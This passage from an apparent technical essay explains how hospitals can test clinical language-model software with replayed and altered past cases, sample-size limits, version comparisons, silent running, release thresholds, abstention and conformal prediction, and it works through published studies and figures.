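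The overall figures here are calculated from the accuracy and recall that the paper reports for each type of error. GPT-4.1 found 319 of the 475 errors (67% recall) and wrongly flagged 95 of the 450 correct notes, for a precision of 77%. GPT-5 found 451 errors (95% recall) but wrongly flagged 216 correct notes, for a precision of 68%. Replacing randomly chosen examples with similar ones cut GPT-4.1's false alarms from 24% of correct notes to 21%, but hardly changed how many notes with errors it flagged. The models did worst on errors that required linking several sentences, such as a treatment plan that ignored earlier test results. The two models were right on 73% and 74% of notes, compared with 80% and 72% for two doctors who checked part of the same set.

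These precision figures depend on half of the notes being wrong. If only 2% were wrong and the models performed as they did in the test, GPT-4.1 would find about 13 of the 20 errors in 1,000 notes and raise 207 false alarms, a precision of 6%. GPT-5 would find 19 and raise 470 false alarms, a precision of 4%. Both are close to the 6.3% precision of the one-prompt design on real radiology reports. A vendor that reports precision on a test set full of planted errors should also report the false-alarm rate on correct outputs, so that a hospital can recalculate precision using its own error rate.

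### Errors already in the record

Checking an answer against the record can't catch an error already in the record. Chung and colleagues describe the entries in their database as "known truths about the patient", and their system treats them that way, so it would label the cold-milk advice from the altered discharge note as supported.

Copying makes this worse. When a doctor signs a note with a wrong diagnosis and colleagues paste it into later notes, the database will contain several supporting entries that all come from one mistake. The same can happen if a model writes the first note. A judge that counts supporting entries would be more confident in an error the more often it had been copied. Since the system stores the author type and date of each entry, software could look for evidence that doesn't come from copied text, such as a laboratory result or a pharmacy's record of what the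 patient collected.

A guideline or drug database would probably catch the cold milk advice, because it is wrong for any patient with that condition. Neither source would catch amoxicillin prescribed to an allergic patient whose chart wrongly lists no allergies.

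## Replaying past cases before release and after every change

A hospital may not discover that a chart wrongly lists no allergies until the patient reacts to amoxicillin. The hospital then knows that the software should have asked the doctor to confirm the allergies first. It can store the case with that answer and run it through every later version of the software, along with hundreds of other past cases.

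"Replay test" is a working name, not a standard term, for a combination of two established methods. The first is regression testing, in which software engineers rerun old tests after each change to check that they haven't broken anything that worked. The second is retrospective validation, in which medical researchers run a system on past patients' records and compare its output with known outcomes or expert judgement, as *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) did. Researchers usually do this once, whereas a hospital repeats a replay test after every change. In a related method, silent running, the software processes live cases but the people treating the patients don't see its output.

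In a replay test, unlike with retries or second checkers, the hospital already knows the right answer. If the right dose is 500 mg, then 1,000 mg counts as an error even if the model gives it on every run with a stated confidence of 98 and a second model agrees. The hospital can also use these cases to check calibration. A replay test estimates how often the software makes such errors, and for which patients, so that the hospital can fix the software or restrict its use. It can't flag a wrong dose that a doctor is about to read.

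Published studies are a poor substitute for replaying past cases. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites Bednarczyk and colleagues' review of 30 studies. Only two studies tested a system on data from outside the institutions or populations used to develop it, and only one analysed the risks to patients.

### Preparing the cases

The hospital needs a random sample of ordinary cases, a set of rare but dangerous ones, and its own past incidents and near misses. It should report the results for each set separately. Only the random sample can show how often errors will occur in daily use, because the other sets contain cases chosen for being difficult.

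Each stored record should end at the moment the doctor needed the answer. If a patient's file still includes the discharge letter, a model asked to diagnose the patient on arrival can copy the diagnosis from the letter. It would then do much better in the test than on the ward.

The hospital also has to store everything else that shaped the output: the exact prompt, the retrieved documents, the model version and the settings. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that any of these can change the software's behaviour without a visible change to the product's code. Storing the retrieved documents also helps to find the cause of a new error. If the software fails with newly retrieved documents but succeeds with the stored ones, the search probably caused the error, not the model.

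Clinicians should write down the right answer before they see the model's output, because a fluent answer could anchor their judgement. For a dose, they can set an acceptable range and mark which doses outside it could cause serious harm. For a summary, which has no single right wording, they can list the facts it must contain. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) uses a short list of this kind instead of the whole record, which may contain outdated information.

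Harm grades need fixed definitions too. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) adapts a five-level scale from medical device assessment. The scale combines the severity of an injury with the number of patients affected, so an error that could kill one patient is "major" and one that could kill several is "catastrophic".

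Nobody can list every possible error in a long text in advance, so clinicians have to grade some errors after the run. They should do this without knowing which version wrote the text. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) took a similar precaution with summaries of 100 randomly chosen past hospital stays. Its 22 physician reviewers didn't know whether a physician or a model had written each summary. Each summary was also reviewed twice, which guarded against a single reviewer's lapses.

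### Why each case needs several runs

A low temperature doesn't guarantee the same output twice. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested five small models on 100 consumer health questions, repeating each question ten times per model at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and question set, 76% to 99% of the answers were unique, not counting differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation.

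Buskila concludes that most of this variation is paraphrase, because the average similarity in meaning between runs was 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1. That is probably right, but the similarity score is not very sensitive to differences in quality. When Buskila used it to compare the answers with reference answers, all five models got about 0.84 or 0.85, whereas another model that judged the same answers for correctness and safety gave average marks from 0.45 to 0.76. The similarity score could easily miss one changed dose in a six-sentence answer, so a replay test should compare doses, drugs and diagnoses directly.

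A tool used in hospitals seems to vary more. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records, across a seven-hospital health system. When the tool generated a second summary for the same patient, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning.

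This result conflicts less with Buskila's than it seems to. Each summary contained about 60 claims, and a pair may have counted as different if even one claim changed. If each claim had a 98.4% chance of staying the same, independently of the others, a summary would stay the same only 38% of the time. Some of the changes may also have been harmless, and if a record gained new notes between the two runs, the second summary should have changed.

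The figure of 12% in the article's title is less certain. An automated detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations. Its creators had compared it with physicians' judgements on only five summaries, where the two disagreed on about 3% of 295 claims. If every disagreement was a false alarm and the detector raised false alarms at the same rate elsewhere, the true rate would be nearer 9%. The article also reports that the tool used an average of 5.8% of each patient's notes and ignored the rest. Many of the unused notes may have been irrelevant or repetitive, so a hospital would need a list of required facts to tell whether the tool had missed anything important.

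Replaying each case only once can miss an error. If the software gives a dangerous dose on one run in five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time and five runs will all miss it 33% of the time. The test should use the same temperature as the live software, because a test at temperature 0 can miss errors that the live software makes only on some runs.

Grading can also vary. Buskila had the judging model mark some answers five times. Its marks were very consistent on one set of questions (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but less so on the medication questions (0.69). The number of claims counted can vary too. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* cites research in which some models split sentences into up to 2.6 times as many facts as others. Four errors are 10% of 40 claims but 4% of 100, so if a hospital changed the model that splits its summaries into claims, the error rate could fall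 without the summaries improving. The hospital should grade both versions with the same software, or use the new software to regrade the old version's stored outputs.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the software makes no serious errors in a random sample of n cases. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean test 5% of the time:

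(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table is again based on five minutes of grading per case.

| Cases without an error | The true rate is probably below | Grading time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |

One error in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Even a test with no errors can miss rare, serious ones, because software that makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases would get through 300 cases without one 74% of the time.

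Repeated runs don't count as extra cases. Running 60 cases five times produces 300 outputs but covers only 60 patients, so it would miss a self-consistent error on any other patient. The limit also applies only to the group that the hospital sampled. If 20 of 300 different patients had failing kidneys and the model made no errors on those 20, its error rate for such patients could still be as high as about 14% (the 3/n shortcut gives 15% because it is less exact for small samples).

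Grading takes less work when software can do it. A program can compare thousands of doses with stored ranges in seconds, so most of the work is setting the ranges, which clinicians do once. Free-text summaries need new grading after every change, so tests of them tend to be small.

### A test with 307,038 calls

Hippocratic AI, a company that sells AI agents for phone calls with patients, ran a much larger test on its own product. The agent handles patient education, follow-up and administration, but doesn't make diagnoses. In *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Bhimani (2025), the company's co-founder and chief medical officer, reports that 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians evaluated 307,038 calls with successive versions of the agent. They could flag errors at several levels of severity. The company's own nurses then reviewed the flagged calls, and physicians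 settled the cases that needed it.

| Version | Correct medical advice | Potential minor harm | Potential severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 1.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

The report lists the three harm rates in order but doesn't name the versions, so matching them to Polaris 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 is an inference. An earlier version gave correct advice about 80% of the time.

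From the first Polaris version to the second, the agent became more accurate and minor harms fell by 90%, but the rate of potentially severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%. The rise could be due to chance, but a hospital that looked only at accuracy would have missed it, which is a good reason to count severe errors separately.

Bhimani concludes from a rate of 0.00% that the third version eliminated severe harm. The strength of that evidence depends on how many calls the version was tested on. Finding no severe harm in 3,000 calls would be compatible with a true rate of 0.1%, the same as the previous version's, whereas finding none in 100,000 would put the rate below about 0.003%.

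A large number of calls also can't correct for errors the callers didn't notice. The second and third stages of review covered only flagged calls, so an unnoticed error counted as correct advice. In the patient-message simulation, at least 65% of the physicians missed each planted error. If callers missed severe errors at a similar rate, the true rates would be about three times the reported rates. The callers may have missed fewer, because their task was to look for errors.

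Each call in the test was unique, so the versions faced different conversations and this was not a replay test. Some of the difference between the versions may come from easier or harder calls. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* now claims more than 725,000 test calls, but more calls would not remove either problem.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

Running both versions on the same cases removes differences in difficulty. Suppose a hospital runs an old and a new version on 1,000 past dosing questions:

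| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The 940 cases where both versions were right or both were wrong contain no information about which version is better, so the comparison depends on the other 60. If the versions were equally good, those 60 should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

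z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.58

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time, so the new version is probably more accurate. If the hospital had tested the versions on two different sets of 1,000 patients, the same rise from 90% to 92% would have had a p-value of about 0.12, which is weak evidence of a difference.

The average matters less than the 20 cases that the new version got wrong and the old one got right. A clinician should read all of them. If one is a tenfold overdose, the hospital should hold back the release until someone has fixed the error, even though the new version is more accurate overall. Doctors using the software may have learned where the old version tends to fail, but they have no experience of the new version's errors.

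Some of the 20 may be due to random variation between runs. To estimate how many, the hospital can compare two runs of the old version on the same cases. If 15 cases go from right to wrong, most of the 20 may have little to do with the update. The hospital can then run both versions 20 more times on each case with a severe error. It may find that the old version also gives the overdose occasionally and that nobody had noticed. The hospital would then have reason to worry about the version in use as well, but still no reason to release the new one. The vendor may withdraw the old version after an update, so the hospital should save plenty of the old version's outputs beforehand.

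If any new severe error blocks release, larger tests will block almost every release, including versions that are safer than the one in use. For example, a version that makes a severe error in 0.1% of cases has about a 95% chance of making at least one in a test of 3,000 cases. A developer could also pass more easily by testing fewer cases, which the hospital can prevent by fixing the size of the test in advance. The hospital can also compare the severe errors that an update introduces with those it removes, and consider whether a simple dose limit would stop the new ones.

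### Eighteen versions of a note-writing tool

Asgari and colleagues made this kind of comparison for consultation notes. GPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, and the researchers changed the prompt or the sequence of steps over 18 experiments, usually with 25 transcripts in each. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript for hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript against the note for omissions. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The doctors received £5 a note, so having two of them check 25 notes after an update would have cost only about £250.

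These are the totals for 25 notes from four of the versions:

| Version | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (experiment 3) | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Model lists facts before writing (experiment 5) | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| New template and style rules (experiment 8) | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Fixed output format with style rules (experiment 11) | 2 | 0 | 54 |

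When the model extracted the facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions almost doubled. The rise in hallucinations is the strongest result in the study, because chance can't plausibly explain it. Asgari and colleagues dropped the extraction step without going on to a full safety assessment. The step sounds like a safety measure, and a developer could easily have released it as one.

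The improvements are harder to interpret. Major hallucinations fell from four to one between experiments 3 and 8, but if five errors fell at random between two equally good versions, the split would be at least that uneven three times in eight. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is better evidence, since chance would produce it about one time in 40 if the omissions were independent. (They probably weren't, because a long or confusing consultation can cause several.)

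It also isn't clear what caused the improvement. Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but the prompts in experiments 3 and 8 differ in several ways. The later prompt had a new template, dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death", and told the model to record important negative findings and to state whether the patient had drug allergies. A hospital that wanted to copy the improvement wouldn't know which of these changes to keep.

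The last two versions show why harm grades matter. Experiment 11 removed all the major omissions but had two major hallucinations, up from one in the previous version. Under a rule against new severe errors, someone would have to read those two sentences before release, even if the totals were good.

Twenty-five notes are also too few to show that errors fall in the lowest level of the framework's likelihood scale, which covers errors in fewer than 1% of notes. Even if none of the 25 notes contains an error, the true error rate could be as high as 11%.

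The paper concludes that the best versions it tested made fewer errors than people do, based on an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But in experiment 17, clinicians wrote notes from the same transcripts, and theirs had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's. Whether the model did better therefore depends on which kind of error a hospital considers worse. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the first prompts they tested.

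### Changing one fact in a past case

Software can do well on past cases while ignoring information that matters. Suppose 90% of the patients in a test have healthy kidneys and need 1,000 mg of a drug, and the rest need 500 mg. A model that ignores kidney function and always answers 1,000 mg will be right 90% of the time.

To expose this with an altered replay, the hospital copies a case, changes one fact that should change the answer, and has a pharmacist write down the new right answer. For example, it can replace a normal kidney test with one that shows severe kidney failure, or add a penicillin allergy to the chart of a patient who received amoxicillin. The software passes only if it gets both the original and the altered case right, so the model that always answers 1,000 mg would fail every pair.

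This tests for the habitual answers described earlier. A hospital also needs the tests that add a patient's religion or sexual orientation, in which the right answer stays the same, because a model that changes its answer whenever anything in the chart changes would pass some altered replays for the wrong reason.

The main difficulty is keeping the rest of the chart consistent. If an old note records that the patient took amoxicillin without problems, adding a penicillin allergy creates a contradiction, and the model's best response may be to ask about it. Someone has to search the record for such conflicts, so altered cases take longer to prepare than ordinary ones. They also can't help estimate the error rate in daily use, because no real patient had that combination of facts.

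### When a good result is misleading

The most familiar problem is leakage, where a model has trained on a test case and learned its answer. The risk is highest with published case reports and public datasets. The mock consultations that Asgari and colleagues used have been public since 2022, so newer models may have trained on them. A hospital's private records carry less risk, unless the vendor trained its model on data from that hospital. Altered replays help with leakage too, because a model that has memorised a case will tend to repeat the original answer.

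Developers can also cause leakage by adjusting a prompt until it does well on the test cases. Suppose they try ten prompts on 100 cases, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 90%. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 94% or 95% by luck. In practice, the prompts will share many errors, so the effect will be smaller. The usual solution is to develop the prompt on one set of cases and keep another set locked away until the final test. The locked set becomes a little less independent each time developers respond to its results, so the hospital should keep adding new cases.

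Past decisions are not always right. If a doctor prescribed the wrong dose and the hospital stored it as the right answer, a model that gives the correct dose will fail the case. Clinicians can correct such records by reviewing the cases where the model disagreed with them. They should also review a random sample of the cases where it agreed, because the model and the record may both be wrong, which is a worse error. The right answer can also change when a guideline does, so each stored answer needs a date and someone responsible for updating it.

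A vendor may change the model without telling the hospital. Buskila notes this risk for commercial models reached over the internet, and does not claim that the commercial model in the study would give repeatable results. The hospital can ask for a fixed model version and for warning before the vendor withdraws it. It can also run a small set of cases every night and compare the results with the previous day's. If an update breaks 10% of cases, a set of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If it breaks 1%, the chance is only 26%. A nightly check of this size will therefore detect a large change quickly but will usually miss a change that introduces a few rare, severe errors. Detecting those requires the full replay test.

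Finally, test cases can be tidier than real ones. Actors in a mock consultation rarely mumble, interrupt each other or bring a relative who answers for them. Even a set of real records can be too tidy if the hospital excluded those with missing results or poor scans. The set is also limited to the kinds of cases that someone has already seen or imagined.

### Silent running

Silent running addresses several of these problems. The software works on today's patients, with all the missing results and contradictory notes in their records, and the model can't have trained on a consultation that took place this morning. The doctor also decides independently, without having seen the software's answer.

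The drawback of testing on new cases is that nobody knows the right answer yet. For some questions the answer comes later, when a laboratory identifies the infection or a scan confirms the diagnosis. For others, a clinician has to grade the output, and should also grade some of the cases where the software and the doctor agreed. Collecting enough cases also takes time. A clinic that asks 50 dosing questions a day needs 60 days to reach 3,000, and if the vendor updates the model halfway through, the results come from two different systems.

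The hospital has to decide in advance what to do if the hidden output contains something urgent. Suppose the software detects signs of a blood clot that the doctor missed. Keeping the output hidden could harm the patient, but showing it would influence the decision the hospital wants to compare it with. The hospital could have a clinician who isn't treating the patient read the most urgent outputs the same day and call the doctor when necessary. It would then exclude those cases from the comparison with the doctor's independent decisions, but still count them when measuring how often the software was right.

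Replay and silent running don't show how clinicians will respond to the software's answers. Software that is wrong in 1% of cases does little harm if clinicians catch most of the errors, but much more if they accept them all. To measure how clinicians respond, the hospital has to show them the output, either in a simulation with planted errors or in a limited release.

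## Deciding what to release, withhold or send to a clinician

After testing its software, a hospital has to decide which outputs clinicians may use as they are, which the software should withhold and which a person should check first. The decision depends on how likely an output is to be right and how much harm it would do if it were wrong. An accuracy of 96% may be plenty for suggesting a follow-up date but far too low for suggesting a chemotherapy dose.

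### The release threshold

Let B be the benefit of releasing a right answer, such as the time it saves, and L the loss from releasing a wrong one. If an answer has a probability c of being right, releasing it is worth cB − (1 − c)L on average. If withholding it is worth nothing, the software should release the answer only when:

cB > (1 − c)L, which gives c > L / (L + B)

When L is 19 times B, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should reject a case, given the losses from an error and from a rejection. Withholding usually involves some loss. If a pharmacist must review each withheld case, and each review counts as a loss of R, the threshold falls to (L − R) / (L + B). With L at 19 times B and R equal to B, the threshold is 0.90.

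The rule depends on the true probability that an answer is right, which may differ from the model's confidence. In the earlier calibration example, the model stated 95% confidence for 800 answers and got 720 right. Releasing them would gain 720B and lose 80 × 19B = 1,520B, so the hospital would do better to release none. If the 95% had been accurate, the gains and losses would have been equal.

Even with good calibration, the rule stops only low-confidence errors. If the software applied the cut-off from the earlier table to the token probabilities of GPT-4o's exam answers, then per 1,000 questions it would withhold 96 wrong answers and release 14 wrong ones along with 703 right ones. With L at 19 times B, the released answers are worth 703B − 266B = 437B, so releasing them makes sense on average despite the 14 errors.

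When an error could kill a patient, raising the threshold soon becomes impractical. The last column of this table uses the 3/n rule to show roughly how many answers above each threshold the hospital would need to grade, and find all correct, to support that threshold.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Release only above | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times the benefit | 0.90 | 30 |
| 19 times | 0.95 | 60 |
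| 99 times | 0.99 | 300 |
| 999 times | 0.999 | 3,000 |

Few hospitals will have 3,000 graded answers about one dangerous drug. A self-consistent error can also score above any threshold. Outputs that could cause serious harm therefore need a check such as a dose limit, a comparison with the patient's record or a pharmacist's review, whatever their score. Software can select these outputs by content, for example by searching for the names of blood thinners and chemotherapy drugs.

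Moving the threshold doesn't make a model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists at predicting loss of blood flow to the brain, a serious complication of a burst aneurysm. The model rated fewer of the patients who developed the complication as "low risk" than the specialists did, because it gave fewer low ratings overall. As a result, it also gave needlessly high ratings to more patients who stayed well.

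### Abstention

Abstention means withholding an answer or handing the case to a person. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines two measures of how well it works. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on those answers, which is the error rate if every error counts the same. In the calibration example, releasing only the 800 answers at 95% confidence gives a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 10%, compared with an error rate of 16% for all 1,000.

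A vendor could instead report the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that this is less useful than the error rate among released answers. A system that answered ten questions out of 100 and got five of them wrong could advertise an error rate of 5%, although half of the answers a doctor saw would be wrong.

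The easiest way to get a model to abstain is to give it the option. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) added an abstain option to medical exam questions. They also made copies of the questions and had GPT-4.1-mini remove details needed to answer them correctly. Even very accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Larger models did little better, and neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning helped much.

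Adding the option to abstain generally made the models more uncertain than removing essential information did. One would expect the opposite from a model that could detect when information was missing. Part of the effect may be arithmetic, because a fifth option takes some probability from the other four. In any case, a hospital shouldn't rely on a model to detect that a patient's kidney test is missing. Ordinary software can check for the test before requesting a dose from the model.

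### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to turn a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Machcha and colleagues aimed for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time.

For example, a hospital might have 99 graded multiple-choice cases. For each one, software calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. It then takes the 90th lowest score. If that is 0.7, the set for a new question includes every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

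If the new case is the same kind of case as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off, and when it is, the set contains the right answer.

If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains two of them, and the software can send the question to a clinician. If one option has a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that option, and the software releases it. If the model gave a wrong option a probability that high, the set would also contain only that option, and the software would release the wrong answer.

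The 90% guarantee allows for such errors, but it applies to all questions together, not just those whose answers the software releases. Suppose the software releases an answer only when the set contains one option, which happens for half of all questions. If the 10% of all sets that miss the right answer fall entirely in that half, 20% of the released answers are wrong. A hospital that applied the guarantee to released answers alone could be accepting twice the error rate it expected.

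The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the graded cases and the new ones are so alike that shuffling them together would make no difference. The method can fail badly when the two groups differ. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease, which were not language models, on hospital records from a different source. The sets contained the right answer only 22% to 25% of the time, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients, so their output looked decisive but was usually wrong.

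The study suggests using such a fall as an alarm that the patients have changed. That could work, but the software can't measure the fall until someone finds out the right answers, so the alarm would come late for a diagnosis that takes months to confirm.

Free text causes another problem because a right answer can be worded in many ways, and software can't list them all. One solution is to sample several answers from the model and build the set from those. But if the model repeats the same wrong dose in every sample, the set can't include the right one. If the right answer appears among the samples for only 80% of the graded cases, no cut-off can produce sets that contain it 90% of the time.

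### Abstaining when every answer agrees

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tried to find errors among answers that had already passed a retry check. They used a system that asks a model each question eight times. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts and asks again, for up to eight rounds. Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave the same answer all eight times in the first round on 59% of the medical exam questions from MedQA. Of those 746 unanimous answers, 100 were wrong. On a much harder exam, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

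To challenge each unanimous answer, the researchers had the model write search queries for evidence against it, used software to retrieve the documents, and had the model answer eight more times with those documents in view. Across three sets of questions, the majority changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones, so most of the wrong answers stayed the same. On MedQA, telling the model to play devil's advocate without any documents changed none of the answers, so the documents seem to have caused the changes.

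The software also compared the reasons the model gave in its eight original answers, on the theory that a model with real knowledge will keep citing the same mechanism. That theory is plausible for some errors, but a model that learned an outdated dose could cite the same outdated reason every time. Combining this comparison with the challenge gave an AUROC of 0.685 on the unanimous MedQA answers.

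To choose a threshold, the researchers set a maximum error rate α and tested many possible thresholds on graded questions. If n answers scored above a threshold and E of them were wrong, they calculated the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were α:

p = Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ E]

If the true error rate were 15%, 18 or fewer errors in 200 answers would occur only about 1% of the time. A threshold passed if this probability was low enough after correcting for the number of thresholds tried, and the software used the passing threshold that released the most answers. Unlike the conformal sets above, this method gives a guarantee about the answers the system releases. It still requires the graded questions and the new ones to come from the same source. When the researchers pooled questions from two exams, no threshold passed.

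With errors limited to 15% of released answers, the system released 55% of the unanimous MedQA answers, and 9.0% of those released were wrong. Per 100 unanimous answers, it withheld about 45, including about eight of the 13 that were wrong. Withholding 45 at random would have caught about six. Only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong, so releasing all of them would also have met the limit. This makes it less impressive that the system could release 89% under the same limit with more graded questions.

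An error rate of 9% is also too high for most clinical uses. Under the release rule, it is acceptable only if a wrong answer does no more than about ten times as much harm as a right one does good. The challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of 72 seconds to produce the answers. Wang and colleagues tested the system only on multiple-choice questions and with models of about eight billion parameters, and haven't tested it with clinicians.

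### Warning the clinician

Software can show a doubtful answer with a warning instead of withholding it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint from the team that ran the earlier trial of erroneous advice, tested this on 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

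The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the recommendations alone or with two warnings. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a confidence rating and a traffic light for the particular case. According to the trial's registry entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and software would average the ratings. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95, 95 and 60 would average about 83 and turn the light red.

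Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The warnings probably helped, but the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Under the registered plan, reproduced in Syfrah (2026), the most accurate main diagnosis would earn 18 points, a reasonable one 9, and each correct supporting or opposing finding 1. The score therefore depends heavily on the main diagnosis in each case.

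The abstract gives only this overall gain. It doesn't report how physicians did when the light was wrong, or whether the warnings made them reject good advice. Both matter more in a hospital than in the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong. If the score averages all six cases and the warnings didn't affect the three with good advice, the gain on the flawed cases was about 15 points. If the warnings lowered scores by 5 points on the cases with good advice, the gain on the flawed ones would have been about 20.

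In a hospital where 4% of the advice is wrong, the first possibility would raise the average score by 0.6 points. The second would lower it by 4 points, because the small loss would apply to the 96% of cases where the advice is right. A hospital can't tell from the overall result whether the warnings would help its own physicians.

The nearest evidence on how clinicians respond to wrong advice shown with a reassuring signal comes from a study of citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer. They resisted 92% of the wrong recommendations that conflicted with their own correct answers when there was no supporting source, but only 35% when there was one.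 Supporting sources also made them more likely to accept correct recommendations (77% compared with 34%).

The citations may not explain all of this difference, since physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may have been more willing to judge that its sources supported it. But a green light on a wrong diagnosis could plausibly have an effect similar to that of the citations, and such a green light is most likely when all three rating models share the error.

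The trial probably made that less likely than it would be in practice. Its errors were deliberate, so the rating models were judging mistakes they might never have made themselves. When ChatGPT makes its own error, GPT-5.1 would be rating an answer from the same model, and the other two models might make the same error. So the light may work best on errors that another check would also have caught. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so we can't tell from it whether the figure alone, which takes almost no resources to display, would have worked as well.

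### A chain of checks

Most hospitals would combine several checks. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the checks interact.

Software produces 10,000 outputs, of which 400 are wrong. Of these errors, 240 are unstable, meaning they tend to change when the software asks the model again, and 160 are stable. Retries flag 90% of the unstable errors and 5% of the stable ones, which leaves 176 errors unflagged (24 unstable and 152 stable). The stable share therefore rises from 40% of all errors to 86% of the unflagged ones.

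A second checker then flags 75% of the unstable errors and 50% of the stable ones. A clinician reads everything that remains and catches 35% of the errors, the highest detection rate for any planted error in the patient-message simulation. This example assumes for now that someone corrects every flagged error.

| Errors left | Unstable | Stable | Total | Total if the checks fail on the same cases |
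|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 240 | 160 | 400 | 400 |
| After retries | 24 | 152 | 176 | 176 |
| After the second checker | 6 | 76 | 82 | 104 |
| After the clinician | 4 | 49 | 53 | 104 |

Across all 400 errors, retries catch 56%, the second checker would catch 65% and the clinician would catch 35%. If the checks were independent, these rates would leave about 40 errors. In this example 53 remain, because retries remove the easy errors and the ones left for the later checks are harder to catch.

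The last column shows the worst case with the same catch rates. The second checker still detects 75% of all unstable errors and 50% of all stable ones, but as many of these as possible are errors that retries have already caught. The clinician would still recognise 35% of the original errors, but only ones that the software has already flagged. The number of errors that reach patients almost doubles, from 53 to 104. A hospital therefore has to use its replay cases to measure each check on the errors that the earlier checks missed.

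The decision to release can depend on whether the two checks fail on the same cases. If retries wrongly flag 5% of the 9,600 correct outputs and the second checker wrongly flags 5% of the rest, there are 936 false alarms in addition to the 318 flagged errors. The software releases the other 8,746 outputs, of which 99.1% are correct. That is just above the 99% threshold that applies when an error does 99 times as much harm as a correct output does good. If the checks fail on the same cases, only 98.8% are correct, and the software shouldn't release them without another check. Both figures are well below the stricter 99.9% threshold.

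Resolving the 1,254 flagged outputs would also take about 105 hours at five minutes each, or 20 minutes for every error found. If reviewers corrected only 90% of the flagged errors, another 32 would reach patients, raising the total from 53 to 85.

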